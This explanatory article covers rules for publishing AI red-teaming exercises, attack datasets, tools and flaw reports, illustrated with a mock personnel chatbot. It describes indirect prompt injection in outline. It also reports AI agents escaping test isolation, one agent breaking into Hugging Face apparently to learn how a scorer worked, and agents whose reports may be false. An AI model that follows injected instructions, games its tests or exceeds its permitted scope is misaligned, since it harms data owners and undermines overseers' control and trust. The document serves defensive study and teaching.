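# Rules and evidence formats for publishing AI security exercises and red-team materials

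## What materials are published, and what kinds of rules govern them?

In AI red-teaming, authorised testers attack an AI system so that its owner learns of weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. For example, they may try to make a chatbot leak private data, explain how to build a weapon or obey a stranger's orders. The term covers safety failures, such as dangerous or abusive answers, as well as ordinary security breaches.

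People who teach or study AI security publish practice systems to attack, competition tasks, collections of attacks, software for running those attacks, and reports of weaknesses in real products. These materials come with rules. Teachers list the systems that students may interact with, and competition organisers define what counts as a win. Companies that invite reports specify what a report must contain and how long the finder should wait before making the weakness public.

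Much of this material is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of science that can be used in healthcare or in a chemical or biological weapons programme. Likewise, a defender can run a published attack on an AI system to test whether the system resists it, and a criminal can use the same attack against someone else's system.

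### Attacks, flaws and incidents

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as "direct" attacks because the attacker is the person typing. It uses "prompt injection" broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a trusted prompt. In the narrower sense that matters for systems that read documents, prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the system reads, so that it follows them. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection. It works because an AI system that summarises emails or searches files puts outside text into the same stream as its designer's instructions, and the model may fail to keep the two apart. Someone who can write into one of those emails or files can therefore insert instructions without prompting the system directly.

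A payload is the exact input that makes an attack work. If the attack is to hide an instruction in a document, the payload is the wording of that instruction, with any formatting it needs. Publication rules depend heavily on the difference between a payload and a description of an attack, because anyone can paste a payload, but a reader with only a description still has to write one.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, gives usable definitions of flaws and incidents. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations". For example, a chatbot that would reveal salaries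 to anyone who asked in the right way has a flaw, and an incident occurs when an employee uses it to read a colleague's salary.

Other sources use these terms more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies "incident reporting" to failures and misuse that were only *potentially* harmful, including those that occur during development. Longpre and colleagues also list "hazard", used by safety engineers, and "vulnerability", used by security professionals. They give both terms the same core meaning, conditions that may lead to an incident.

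In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the affected parties and allows time for a fix before publishing. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo.

### Red-teaming in security and in AI

"Red-teaming" means different things in computer security and in AI, the two fields that use the term most. In computer security, a red team imitates an adversary against a working organisation, on terms both sides agree beforehand. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats this imitation as the defining feature of the practice. NIST's glossary defines AI red-teaming more broadly, as a "structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system, so imitating an adversary is optional. The 2023 US executive order from which NIST took the definition counted discriminatory output among the flaws, and a chatbot can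 discriminate against a job applicant without an attacker.

People in the field also disagree about how to describe red-teaming. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test AI systems under contract described their work as adversarial simulation, while a risk manager likened it to content moderation done in advance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated red-teaming also overlaps with benchmarking, which involves running a fixed set of tests on several models and comparing their scores.

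The fullest early account of this inconsistency is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey for the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and classified 104 research papers. They found that red-teaming practices differed in purpose, target, setting and reporting.

- **Purpose.** Some teams looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security. More of them had a broad brief to find "harmful" behaviour.
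- **Target.** Most testers worked on a model through a programming interface. Some experts received versions without safety guardrails.
- **Setting.** Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. The short sessions had a cost: some testers kept returning to the area where harmful output came easily.
- **Reporting.** Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and the full set of attacks in one. No common standard told them what to disclose.

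Six cases are few, and the survey could see only what companies chose to make public, so it cannot show how carefully they worked in private. The variety has held up in a larger sample, though. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, among them length, time allowed, forbidden actions and the form of the report. (Three authors worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent check.)

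The most telling evidence on rules may be a comparison by Sinha and colleagues of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming. None of the security papers described a team attacking an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its host agree on what the team may do. Some AI teams may have made such an agreement without reporting it, but the omission suggests that AI researchers did not regard it as part of the method. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become part of the security profession, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise urges AI teams to adopt that profession's testing and reporting practices. Others hold that AI differs too much from ordinary software for the structure of security red-teaming to fit.

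### Five kinds of material

| Material | Usual publishers | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises and labs | Universities, training firms, security groups | Learners and their teachers |
| Competition tasks | Conference organisers, companies, public institutes | Contestants, and later anyone who practises on old tasks |
| Attack datasets | Research groups and AI developers | People who test models or train defences |
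| Testing tools | Software companies, public institutes, researchers | Red teams and developers |
| Reports of flaws | Researchers and users, often through a company or database | The developer first, then other affected parties and the public |

An exercise is a practice task in which people or AI agents attack or defend a system set up for that purpose. A lab supplies the system ready to run. The scenario is the written description of the task, including its target, setting, goal, limits and test of success.

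Competition tasks are often capture the flag (CTF) challenges, in which solving the task reveals a secret string, the flag, that proves the solution. Security trainers also teach with CTFs, so a lab and a competition task may have identical contents. But a competition organiser must give contestants equal conditions and keep solutions secret, because a leak ruins the event.

An attack dataset is a collection of inputs for testing models, often with the models' replies, and many datasets contain working payloads. The only full release in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey held 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had written for Anthropic, which published them to help others test their own models. Gaps in a dataset also affect later work that uses it. Researchers have trained detectors of offensive language on a set of hostile conversations from Meta, but Feffer and colleagues point out that such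 sets cover only certain types of offensive reply. Models now write attacks too, and the comparison of major datasets in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) distinguishes between those produced by people, by models and by both together.

Testing tools run attacks and record the results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed 23 resources. Eighteen could test a target directly, and five only assisted a tester, for instance by generating prompts. The review places the tools on a spectrum from benchmark-style tools to harnesses. A benchmark-style tool, such as NVIDIA's Garak, comes with its own prompts and fixed assumptions about the attacker. A harness, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, provides the software for running tests, and the team supplies the tests. A publisher can therefore release a harness without releasing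 any attacks, which is mostly not possible with a benchmark-style tool.

Flaw reports concern systems that people already use. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for submitting these reports. Four belong to AI developers (OpenAI runs two) and accept reports only about the developer's own products. Three belong to security bodies, such as the US agency CISA, and five belong to projects that collect AI flaws or incidents from any source. Some people post the jailbreaks they find on social media instead.

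### An example: the personnel chatbot

Suppose a university lab builds a chatbot for the personnel department of an imaginary company. The chatbot answers questions about leave and pay, and reads documents that staff upload. The lab invents every employee and plants one employee record containing a marker, a unique string of characters. In this prompt injection exercise, learners must use a document the chatbot reads to make it reveal that record.

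Because the employees are invented, a successful attack exposes no real person. If the marker appears in the chatbot's answer, the planted record has leaked. Without the marker, testers could mistake a convincing personnel record that the chatbot made up for a real leak.

The scenario is artificial but plausible. CSET gives an example from real red-teaming in which an office assistant that can read email and company data follows hidden instructions to send the data to an attacker.

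Some weeks into the course, one learner finds that the same kind of attack works on a commercial product that other people rely on. Nobody has come to harm yet if her test touched only her own account and documents, but if it retrieved a stranger's record, she has caused an incident.

### Four kinds of rule

Conduct rules set out what a participant may do. In security work they usually take the form of rules of engagement, an agreed statement of what the team may test, when and how, and what is forbidden. The scope is the set of systems, accounts, data and techniques that the rules allow. The lab's rules might permit any attack on the mock chatbot and none on the university's servers or other learners' accounts. They cannot authorise an attack on the commercial product, because the lab does not own it. Whether the learner may test that product depends on the vendor's terms and the law, and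 in particular on any safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers who keep to stated conditions. Conduct rules for AI agents can look very different. Feffer, Qian and colleagues found that instructions for people frequently state what not to do, while instructions for automated attackers often assert that the agent has no ethical constraints.

*What is being tested?* A scenario schema is a fixed list of fields that must be completed for every scenario, often in a form that software can read. For the chatbot, it would record the model and its version, the documents the chatbot can read, the attacker's position, the goal and the marker. According to CSET, the threat model, which describes who might attack what and with what effect, determines which tests are fair and what counts as a harmful result.

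The wording of a task changes what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues rewrote the instructions of five real exercises into 45 versions and had the same AI attacker use them in 22,500 attacks against five models. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both had higher success rates than those in between. Because the attacker was a model, the size of the effect on human learners is unknown. The experiment also left each template's limits on conduct in place, so it cannot isolate their effect. Still, the findings are a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results.

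An evidence format sets out what a participant or finder must submit to support a claim about what happened. The lab could ask for the uploaded document, the complete conversation and the marker. Tools differ in how much of this they keep. CSET contrasts full logs, which let a reader check each exchange but soon become unwieldy, with summary figures such as the attack success rate, which are easy to compare but hide the variation between attempts. The learner's task is harder with the commercial product because nobody planted a marker there, so she must find another way to show that the text was real data and not made up by the model.

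Scenario schemas and evidence formats both need a rubric, a written scale that defines what earns each score. Learners can check a scenario's rubric beforehand to see whether half a record earns half the marks. In a flaw report, the rubric is used to grade severity. More than half of the testing tools in CSET's review use an AI model for scoring, and the reviewer found nothing in those tools' documentation about how reliable the scores are.

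Release rules determine what others may see and when. They cover embargoes, whether to publish a payload or only describe it, and gated access, meaning release only to people whom the publisher has checked or who have accepted conditions. The lab might publish the chatbot and the scenario freely but give model solutions only to teachers. The learner should tell the vendor before she tells her class. The rules conflict here because her exact document is the evidence that would best convince the vendor, but it is also what a criminal would most want. A common solution is to write two accounts, a complete one for the people who must fix the flaw and a less detailed one for everyone else. This requires an evidence format that keeps the payload separate from the rest of the report.

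## Why publish attack exercises at all, and what harm could follow?

People in security give several reasons for publishing attacks instead of only reporting flaws to vendors. Defenders need to know how attacks work, and other researchers need to check results. Publicity makes vendors repair their products, and shared exercises bring new people into the field. Each reason justifies publishing something slightly different, so a good argument for releasing a practice lab can be a poor one for releasing a payload.

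### Teaching defenders, checking results, pressing vendors

Someone who has never watched a hidden instruction take over an email assistant may not think to test for one. Few people in security dispute that defenders should study attacks. Pike (2013), in *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, interviewed 206 security professionals at three conferences, and every one of them wanted universities to teach ethical hacking, the lawful use of attack techniques. (They all worked in the industry already, so the unanimity is less impressive than it sounds.)

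The usual objection to publishing attack exercises is that criminals read them too. A narrower but stronger objection is that defenders can learn how a kind of attack works from a description and a mock target. Teaching defenders is therefore a reason to publish the personnel chatbot and its scenario, but a much weaker reason to publish a payload that works today against a product other people rely on.

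A better argument for releasing payloads is that other researchers need them to check results. Suppose a research group claims that its attack succeeds against a model four times in ten. Another group can't repeat the test without the exact inputs, the model version, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, so one successful transcript is weak evidence of the success rate.

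Developers who publish their code may still leave out what reviewers need to verify their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. The developers of 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. These are not security tools, so the figures are only an analogy, but a developer who released attack tools in the same way would give attackers code they could run without giving reviewers enough to verify the results.

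Not everyone has to be able to check an attack. Gated access would let selected researchers rerun it, but fewer people could check it, and probably few of them would be outsiders.

The longest-running dispute is over whether to publish weaknesses and tools openly. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), practitioners favoured full disclosure, which means publishing a weakness or a tool openly to force defenders to act. Vendors and the emergency response teams that coordinate security warnings preferred private notice first, an approach known as coordinated disclosure. Full disclosure lets attackers learn of the weakness on the same day as the people who must fix it. Coordinated disclosure keeps much of the pressure on defenders, because the finder can still publish when the embargo ends.

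A willing vendor may fix flaws without the threat of publication. Happe and colleagues cite the experience of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not freely available to the public. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The threat matters more when a vendor ignores private reports, because the finder may have no other way to press for a fix. Even then, a vendor can't fix a flaw if nobody knows how. A vendor under pressure over prompt injection, for example, might block the published wording and leave the underlying weakness in place.

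### Do competition tasks teach newcomers?

Shared exercises give people a lawful target to practise on, even if they have no employer to train them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether CTF tasks are an effective way to learn adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them.

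They began with an online survey of 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media. None mentioned CTF platforms.

The researchers then built two challenges for picoCTF, a university-run competition website, and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Both covered data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. In the beginner's task, students typed sentences into a text classifier that retrained itself on each one, and had to raise its confidence above 80% in six product categories. In the advanced task, they had to feed misleading sentences to a bakery's chatbot until it misidentified a particular cookie. Students had 15 minutes for each task.

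Twelve of the 15 students solved the beginner's task, and nobody solved the advanced one. Only the advanced task was an attack, so no student in the study completed an attack on a model, which matters more than the study's conclusions suggest. The beginner's task shows how a model changes with its inputs, which a student has to understand before poisoning one. Lack of time may partly explain why nobody solved the advanced task. Nearly half the students said 15 minutes was too short for it, and they suggested 30 on average.

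Kakkad and colleagues asked students for their opinions before and after the tasks but did not test their knowledge. Afterwards, students were more positive about CTFs as a way to learn subjects such as machine learning, and more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they agreed slightly less that CTFs are good for learning security. The recruiters had asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and about 93% of the students had played CTFs before.

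The study better supports the smaller claim that there is a gap to fill. Nine of the 15 students had learned about attacks on websites from CTFs, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them. It is still unclear whether a good set of tasks would fill the gap.

Happe and colleagues raise a different worry about newcomers. Security professionals used to learn ethics along with their skills, over years of education and work. Someone who tells an AI agent to write an attack learns neither, and may be unable to judge whether the result does what they intended. This worry applies more to the agent than to a well-run exercise, which can teach limits along with the attack.

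### The older dispute about teaching people to hack

Universities were debating the risks of teaching hacking long before chatbots existed. Pike distinguishes two risks. Students may use the skills to harm society, and the training may draw them into crimes whose seriousness they do not grasp. He cites a 2007 study which found that both law-abiding and criminal hackers understood the consequences of illegal hacking, but college students did not. He also doubts that ethics lessons are enough, because teachers usually tell students what they may share or access, and students get little practice deciding for themselves.

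Pike therefore asked his 206 professionals, without suggesting answers, what would help students stay within the law. At least 80 people suggested each of four things: law-abiding peer groups, competitions, recognition (such as leaderboards) and tasks that keep pace with a student's skill. He did not test whether any of these reduces crime, and he concedes that talks at the conferences on competitions and mutual support may have influenced the answers.

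According to Happe and colleagues, Pike and an earlier paper by Jamil and Khan (2011) both conclude that competent defenders have to learn attacks, and both propose codes of conduct, supervision and certification requirements. This summary fits Pike only loosely. He wants peer groups with ethical codes, but his proposals rely more on belonging and ambition than on control.

*Ethical Hacking in Information Security Curricula* (2016) reports a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour after ethical hacking training, based on a survey and logs of students' malicious activity. It still recommends practical labs in both attack and defence, with steps to limit misbehaviour and the institution's liability. Hartley's *Ethical Hacking Pedagogy* (2015) also examined the arguments on both sides and highlighted hands-on teaching, with soft skills alongside technical ones.

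None of these papers calls for an end to teaching attacks, but their safeguards mostly assume that the teacher knows the student. A university can supervise its own lab and shut out someone who misuses it, but once it posts the lab online, it doesn't know who is practising. The publisher can include a code of conduct with the files, but it can supervise and certify users only if it controls access.

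### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the disclosure debate mostly had ordinary software in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, question whether AI researchers should adopt those conclusions. They argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, so other fields should not copy the norms of software security wholesale.

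The harm from publishing an attack method depends partly on whether attackers would find it anyway. If other groups are likely to discover it within weeks, secrecy delays attackers only briefly and leaves defenders uninformed. If finding it took a rare insight, publication may give attackers something they would otherwise have lacked for years. In the personnel chatbot's case, the general idea of hiding an instruction in a document is already well known, so describing it again changes almost nothing. Publishing a particular wording that gets past a particular product's defences could give attackers something new.

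The harm from publishing an attack also depends on whether the weakness can be fixed. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary software bug once they learn of it, but no patch can help people hear that a convincing imitation of a relative's voice is fake. Prompt injection falls between these cases because developers can make it harder without removing its cause.

A fix protects only the people it reaches. The operator of a hosted chatbot can update it for every customer at once, but someone who has downloaded a model may run the old copy indefinitely. A month after the hosted service blocks a payload, publishing it could therefore be fairly safe for that service's customers but still dangerous to everyone using the downloaded version.

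Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with locks, biology and nuclear research. When someone publishes a way to open a common lock, fixing the problem may require a locksmith at every door. In biology, a remedy may take years to develop, and life scientists have their own oversight arrangements. Software seems unusual in that repairs are often available and cheap to distribute.

The form of a release also affects who benefits. An insight mainly helps people skilled enough to build something from it, while code also helps people who can only run it. Releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, saves recipients the cost of training.

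The framework offers an argument but no measurements. Self-interest can also easily bias estimates of its first variable. A researcher who wants to publish will tend to conclude that attackers would have found the method anyway, while a vendor who wants silence will tend to conclude the opposite. Judgements made at publication also go out of date quickly because of AI agents.

### Tools that change after their release

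A penetration tester breaks into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In an AI agent built for this work, a language model selects the steps, and a harness of ordinary code connects it to hacking tools. Happe and colleagues argue that the actions, impact and users of such agents are all "indeterminate", and they know of no earlier class of attack tool for which all three were.

Older tools mostly work through a known list of actions and give similar results each time. An agent's model chooses its steps, and its later report of them may be false. Users can also replace the model without changing the harness. Happe and Cito report that Cochise, an agent they built, improved 16- to 25-fold with newer models. Researchers often defend a release by saying that their prototype is too weak for criminals to use. Even if that is true at publication, it may be false a year later without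 any change to the published code.

The impact of an attack agent is open-ended because its author does not choose the target. A researcher who writes an attack on one bug can warn the vendor and wait for the patch, but someone who publishes an agent that attacks whatever its user points it at has no particular vendor to warn, so coordinated disclosure isn't possible. If the agent finds a specific bug, its operator can and should still report it. A web page could also use a prompt injection to make the agent attack someone else.

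The range of possible users grows because the model supplies skill that an attacker once had to learn.

Happe and colleagues accept that each kind of uncertainty has appeared before. A fuzzer feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. Its discoveries are unpredictable, but it only produces findings and needs a capable operator. A network scanner can have unpredictable effects in a power station, but access and rules of engagement limit the danger there. Metasploit gave many people ready-made attacks, but the attacks came from a curated collection and the operator picked the targets. In each case one limit made up for the loss of another, but they think no firm limit is left to do so with AI agents.

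Requiring a human to approve each step can keep an honest tester's agent within scope, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack.

This is a conceptual argument, and their own example can also be used against it. If a better model accounts for most of the improvement, withholding the harness achieves less, because an attacker with the same model might have it write another. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever releases the model. Happe and colleagues partly take this view. They generally favour open weights, but recommend that developers keep models with offensive capabilities closed and check who their customers are. They also ask harness authors to publish which actions the harness should refuse and which it cannot prevent.

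Gating also hinders defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to investigate the breach with their preferred model, but its cybersecurity safeguards blocked their requests. They used an open-weight model instead.

### The case for teaching the agents themselves

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) share much of this worry in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, but reach a bolder conclusion. They argue that skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic attacks on everyone else. An agent can tailor attacks to thousands of small targets, and this can be profitable even if most of the attacks fail. For example, if an agent attacks 10,000 businesses at a cost of $1 each and 50 of them pay $400 each, its owner makes a profit of $10,000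 despite a 99.5% failure rate.

Safeguards inside commercial models do not stop an attacker who controls an open-weight model and can train the refusals out of it. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to build strong attacking agents first, under three kinds of control:

- Developers would test each version's offensive ability and assign it to a release tier, which decides where and how it may operate.
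- The attacking agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, isolated copies of real systems with tamper-evident logs of every action.
- Developers would use the results to train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair weaknesses, and would release those.

One reply to the objection that criminals will avoid unreliable agents is that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money. A later case supports this reply. Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 ransomware operation as the first documented one carried out entirely by a language model.

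The plan for containment is weaker. In the same paper, Zhuo and colleagues dismiss access controls as a lasting defence because gated models can leak and other people can reproduce them. Their own release tiers have the same problem, and any leaked model would be one trained to attack. Isolation has also failed in practice, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations during tests in 2026. It is also unclear whether an agent can explain a weakness well enough to repair it without helping someone exploit it.

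The position is still hard to dismiss. If attackers will have such agents anyway, a defender who refuses to study them gives up knowledge without preventing anything. The dispute therefore depends on Shevlane and Dafoe's first variable, which is how soon attackers would obtain such agents unaided and how much a leak would speed them up.

### The harms and the rules that answer them

| Harm | How it could happen | Rule that answers it |
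|---|---|---|
| Uplift: attackers can do more than existing tools and information allow | A publisher releases a working payload or an effective tool | Describe, delay or gate the working parts |
| Unauthorised testing of live systems | A learner tries the lab's attack on a real product | Rules of engagement with a written scope |
| Exposure of real data | A successful attack retrieves a stranger's records | Use invented data and planted markers; stop when real data appears |
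| Unlawful content | A test makes a model produce material that is itself illegal | Forbid those outputs and test with a lawful stand-in |
| Unsupported claims of compromise | A finder takes invented text for a leak | Require evidence that someone else can check |
| Spoiled tests | Solutions leak before or after a competition | Keep solutions private and replace old tasks |

Uplift is the hardest of these to demonstrate. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source agent harness in an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in July 2026. The case shows that attackers use public tools, but not that this attacker would have failed without one. In the abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Happe and colleagues reviewed, attackers mostly used language models to speed up familiar work and rarely used them for new kinds of attack.

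Unauthorised testing often exposes other people's data. A learner testing a commercial product may intend only to confirm a flaw but see a stranger's salary. Rules about publication can't prevent this because they apply only after she has seen the record. The exercise's scope therefore has to exclude other people's accounts, and its instructions have to tell her to stop if she sees someone else's data, keep no more of it than she must, and tell the product's owner.

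Exercises need a stricter limit when the content itself is unlawful. In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, sometimes including computer-generated ones, and a tester's good intentions may be no defence. A tester who generated such an image to prove a flaw could therefore be committing an offence. Organisers have to forbid the attempt and find a lawful request that tests the same safeguard.

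False claims waste the time of the people who must check them. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, used to find that about 15% of the security reports they received were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, while AI-generated reports pushed the total to a record. Submission forms, attempts to detect AI text and reputation checks did not solve the problem, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. So an evidence format is not enough by itself, because a language model can fill in a form. It helps when it requires something a model can't plausibly invent, such as a planted marker or a test the recipient can rerun. AI-assisted reports to cURL have since improved so much that its maintainers spend hours a day on good ones.

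A leaked solution can spoil a test of AI models for longer than it spoils a competition, because later models may learn the answer in training. Zhuo and colleagues warn that agents may also exploit flaws in a CTF's environment instead of solving the intended problem. Happe and colleagues describe the Hugging Face break-in as an agent's attempt to fetch a solution, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. Keeping solutions private protects the test but makes a published score harder for outsiders to verify, so the organiser needs at least one independent checker with access to the solutions.

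## What rules must participants and organisers follow?

Before a learner attacks the personnel chatbot, she needs to know who has given permission, which systems it covers, what she must leave alone and when she must stop. Professional testers agree these rules of engagement with a client, while teachers and competition organisers usually write them alone and require participants to accept them.

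Many clauses protect people who never agreed to take part, such as the owner of a neighbouring server or a stranger whose record appears in a model's answer. Others protect participants. Breaking into a computer is a crime in many countries, and often only the owner's permission makes a test lawful, so participants must be able to show that they had it.

### A rule sheet for the personnel chatbot

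The university's rules could fit on one page. The clauses below cover authorisation, scope, forbidden actions, the time window, other participants, data, stopping and reporting, publication, and the university's duties.

1. The university owns the mock chatbot and permits enrolled students to attack it. The model runs on the university's own servers, under a licence that allows this testing.
2. You may attack the chatbot at the address on the course page, from your own student account, with documents you have written yourself. Everything else is out of scope, including the server, the marking system, other accounts and all commercial products.
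3. Do not overload the chatbot, alter its planted records, trick staff into helping you or ask for material that is illegal to possess.
4. The lab runs from 9 March to 3 April. Your permission ends when it closes, even if the chatbot still answers.
5. Do not read or change other students' uploads, and do not share the marker.
6. We invented every employee. If you see anything that may concern a real person, do not copy it or look for more.
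7. Stop if you see real data, reach a system outside the scope or break something. Tell the lab contact the same day what you did, when, and what you saw. If you are unsure whether something is in scope, ask and wait for an answer.
8. After the lab closes you may describe your method in public, but not publish the documents that worked. If you think the attack would work on a real product, do not try it there. Tell the course staff, who will help you approach the vendor.
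9. We will keep the lab separate from our real systems and answer questions about scope within one working day. We will not discipline a student who keeps to these rules, or who makes an honest mistake and reports it promptly.

Clause 2 lists what students may attack and excludes the rest. If the university listed forbidden systems instead, students could claim permission for any system it forgot to list.

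The dates in clause 4 matter because the address can stay in use after the lab ends. If the university later put a real personnel assistant there, a student with an old rule sheet might attack it in good faith.

Clause 6 is hard to reconcile with the need for proof. A finder wants to keep the leaked record as proof of the leak, but the person it describes would rather nobody kept it. In the lab the marker is enough proof, but on a real system a tester needs some other minimal proof. *Lab Specification*, an unsigned course page on the law and ethics of AI security testing, gives a sample entry in which a tester who gains access to a model's weights records the file's location, size and hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents). The owner can confirm the claim by calculating the hash of the original file. This works less well for a sentence in a chatbot's answer, because the owner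 must first know which text to compare.

Clause 7 depends on clause 9, because a student who expects punishment for touching the wrong server has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Three competitions compared

Competition organisers have had to settle the same points for large groups of strangers. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, has *Rules* for the eCTF, a contest in which student teams design a secure electronic device and then attack one another's designs. *Rules & Code of Conduct*, from the software security charity OWASP, covers a contest in which people find and fix weaknesses in deliberately insecure applications. *Rules of Engagement* (2022) covers the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC), in which student teams test a simulated company and report to it as consultants would.

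None of these is a contest in AI red-teaming, but most of their clauses would carry over to one.

| Clause | MITRE (eCTF) | OWASP | CPTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Designated student designs, in the attack phase only | Six named applications | Targets in the organisers' scope of work |
| Off limits | MITRE's tools, infrastructure and bootloader (start-up software) | Scoring system, leaderboard, other contestants' copies | Other teams, staff, supporting systems, host institutions, public internet resources |
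| Doubt about scope | Ask before attacking | No specific clause | Ask before engaging the target |
| Proof of success | The flag, plus a description that lets the defender fix the flaw | A repair that passes an automatic test | How and when the team found and exploited the issue, plus a repair plan |
| Sharing | Attackers receive source code and documents; teams may not share flags | No full solutions or patches during the event | Technical details of the contest stay private until the finals end |
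| AI tools | AI-written code allowed, reliance on it discouraged | Encouraged | No specific clause |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from the competition | Loss of a place in the event | Disqualification and referral to the authorities |

MITRE gives every design to the teams that will attack it, to discourage "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Sharing designs is also meant to speed up the development of attacks and encourage both sides to use more sophisticated techniques. A ban on deliberately unreadable source code supports this sharing, although teams may still disguise the program when they compile or run it.

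OWASP bans publishing solutions, but its contestants work on their own copies of the applications' code, so they can see how the target works, as eCTF contestants can. Both organisers share the target and withhold the answer, which is the flag in the eCTF and the patch in OWASP's contest. The same approach for the personnel chatbot would give students the system's instructions and design but keep the marker and the successful documents private. Students would learn whether the defence survives an informed attacker, but they'd get less practice at finding out how an unfamiliar system works.

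MITRE also limits the defenders. A device may not permanently disable itself when it detects an attack, and it may impose a penalty delay of at most five seconds. Without these limits, a team could win by building an unusable device. An AI exercise with student defenders needs an equivalent rule, because a team could otherwise prevent leaks by building a chatbot that refuses every question.

CPTC's rules come closest to those of a professional engagement. Teams may use social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) only where the organisers have expressly included it, and only against people the organisers have named. Even a port scan, which checks what network services a machine offers, counts as offensive activity if the machine is out of scope. Teams that want to bring their own scripts must apply at least two weeks ahead and keep the scripts in a public repository.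 This removes the advantage of secret tools because all the other teams can read the scripts, but so can anyone else on the internet.

CPTC gives teams a reason to admit mistakes. A team that causes damage can file an incident report covering the machines involved, a timeline, the effects and a plan to fix the damage. A thorough and timely report may reduce the penalty, but a vague or late one will not. CPTC can still disqualify someone who altered a system by accident.

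Once the finals are over, CPTC also encourages teams to publish whatever they learned about the competition, except real people's personal information. Flaws in a vendor's equipment or in public open-source software must stay private until the finder has coordinated disclosure with the vendor or authors and with competition officials. This restriction still applies after the contest ends because other people rely on the product. Clause 8 of the university's sheet also separates these two kinds of information, which learners easily confuse.

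All three documents bind participants much more tightly than organisers. MITRE may change its rules at any time, and OWASP and CPTC make their decisions final. CPTC may publish logs of network activity and takes no responsibility for login details that competitors put on its network. None of the three includes a promise to protect participants who follow the rules if an outsider complains. This gap may be tolerable when organisers supply every target, but it is serious when part of the target belongs to someone else, as it often does in AI.

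### When someone else owns the model

Most organisations that offer a chatbot rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and build an application around it. The organisation, known as the deployer, can authorise attacks on its own instructions, documents and tools, but it cannot waive the provider's terms.

A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, which usually includes trying to get forbidden output from it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms of service, so the provider can close the account or take legal action. If the university rented its model, the provider could close the university's account because a student tried to jailbreak the model, and any other course that used the account would lose access too. The second sentence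 of clause 1 is meant to prevent this.

*Lab Specification* shows how a tester might write this double permission into a scope file, a version of the scope that software can read. It has no legal authority, but the design is clear. One list holds the parts that the deployer controls, such as stored documents and connected tools, with the techniques allowed on each. Another holds what the provider controls, such as the model's weights and its trained refusals. A tester may use a technique on the provider's list only if at least one of three conditions holds:

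- The provider's terms permit it.
- The provider has given a written waiver that has not expired.
- The deployer owns the model and runs it itself.

If none of them holds, the software blocks the technique. It also blocks unlisted techniques, model versions that were not agreed, and all work after the engagement's end date. For the personnel chatbot on a rented model, the file could allow students to upload hostile documents but block attempts to break the model's refusals until the provider had signed a waiver. A hostile document might contain a jailbreak, so the file's author would have to define where the permitted technique ends.

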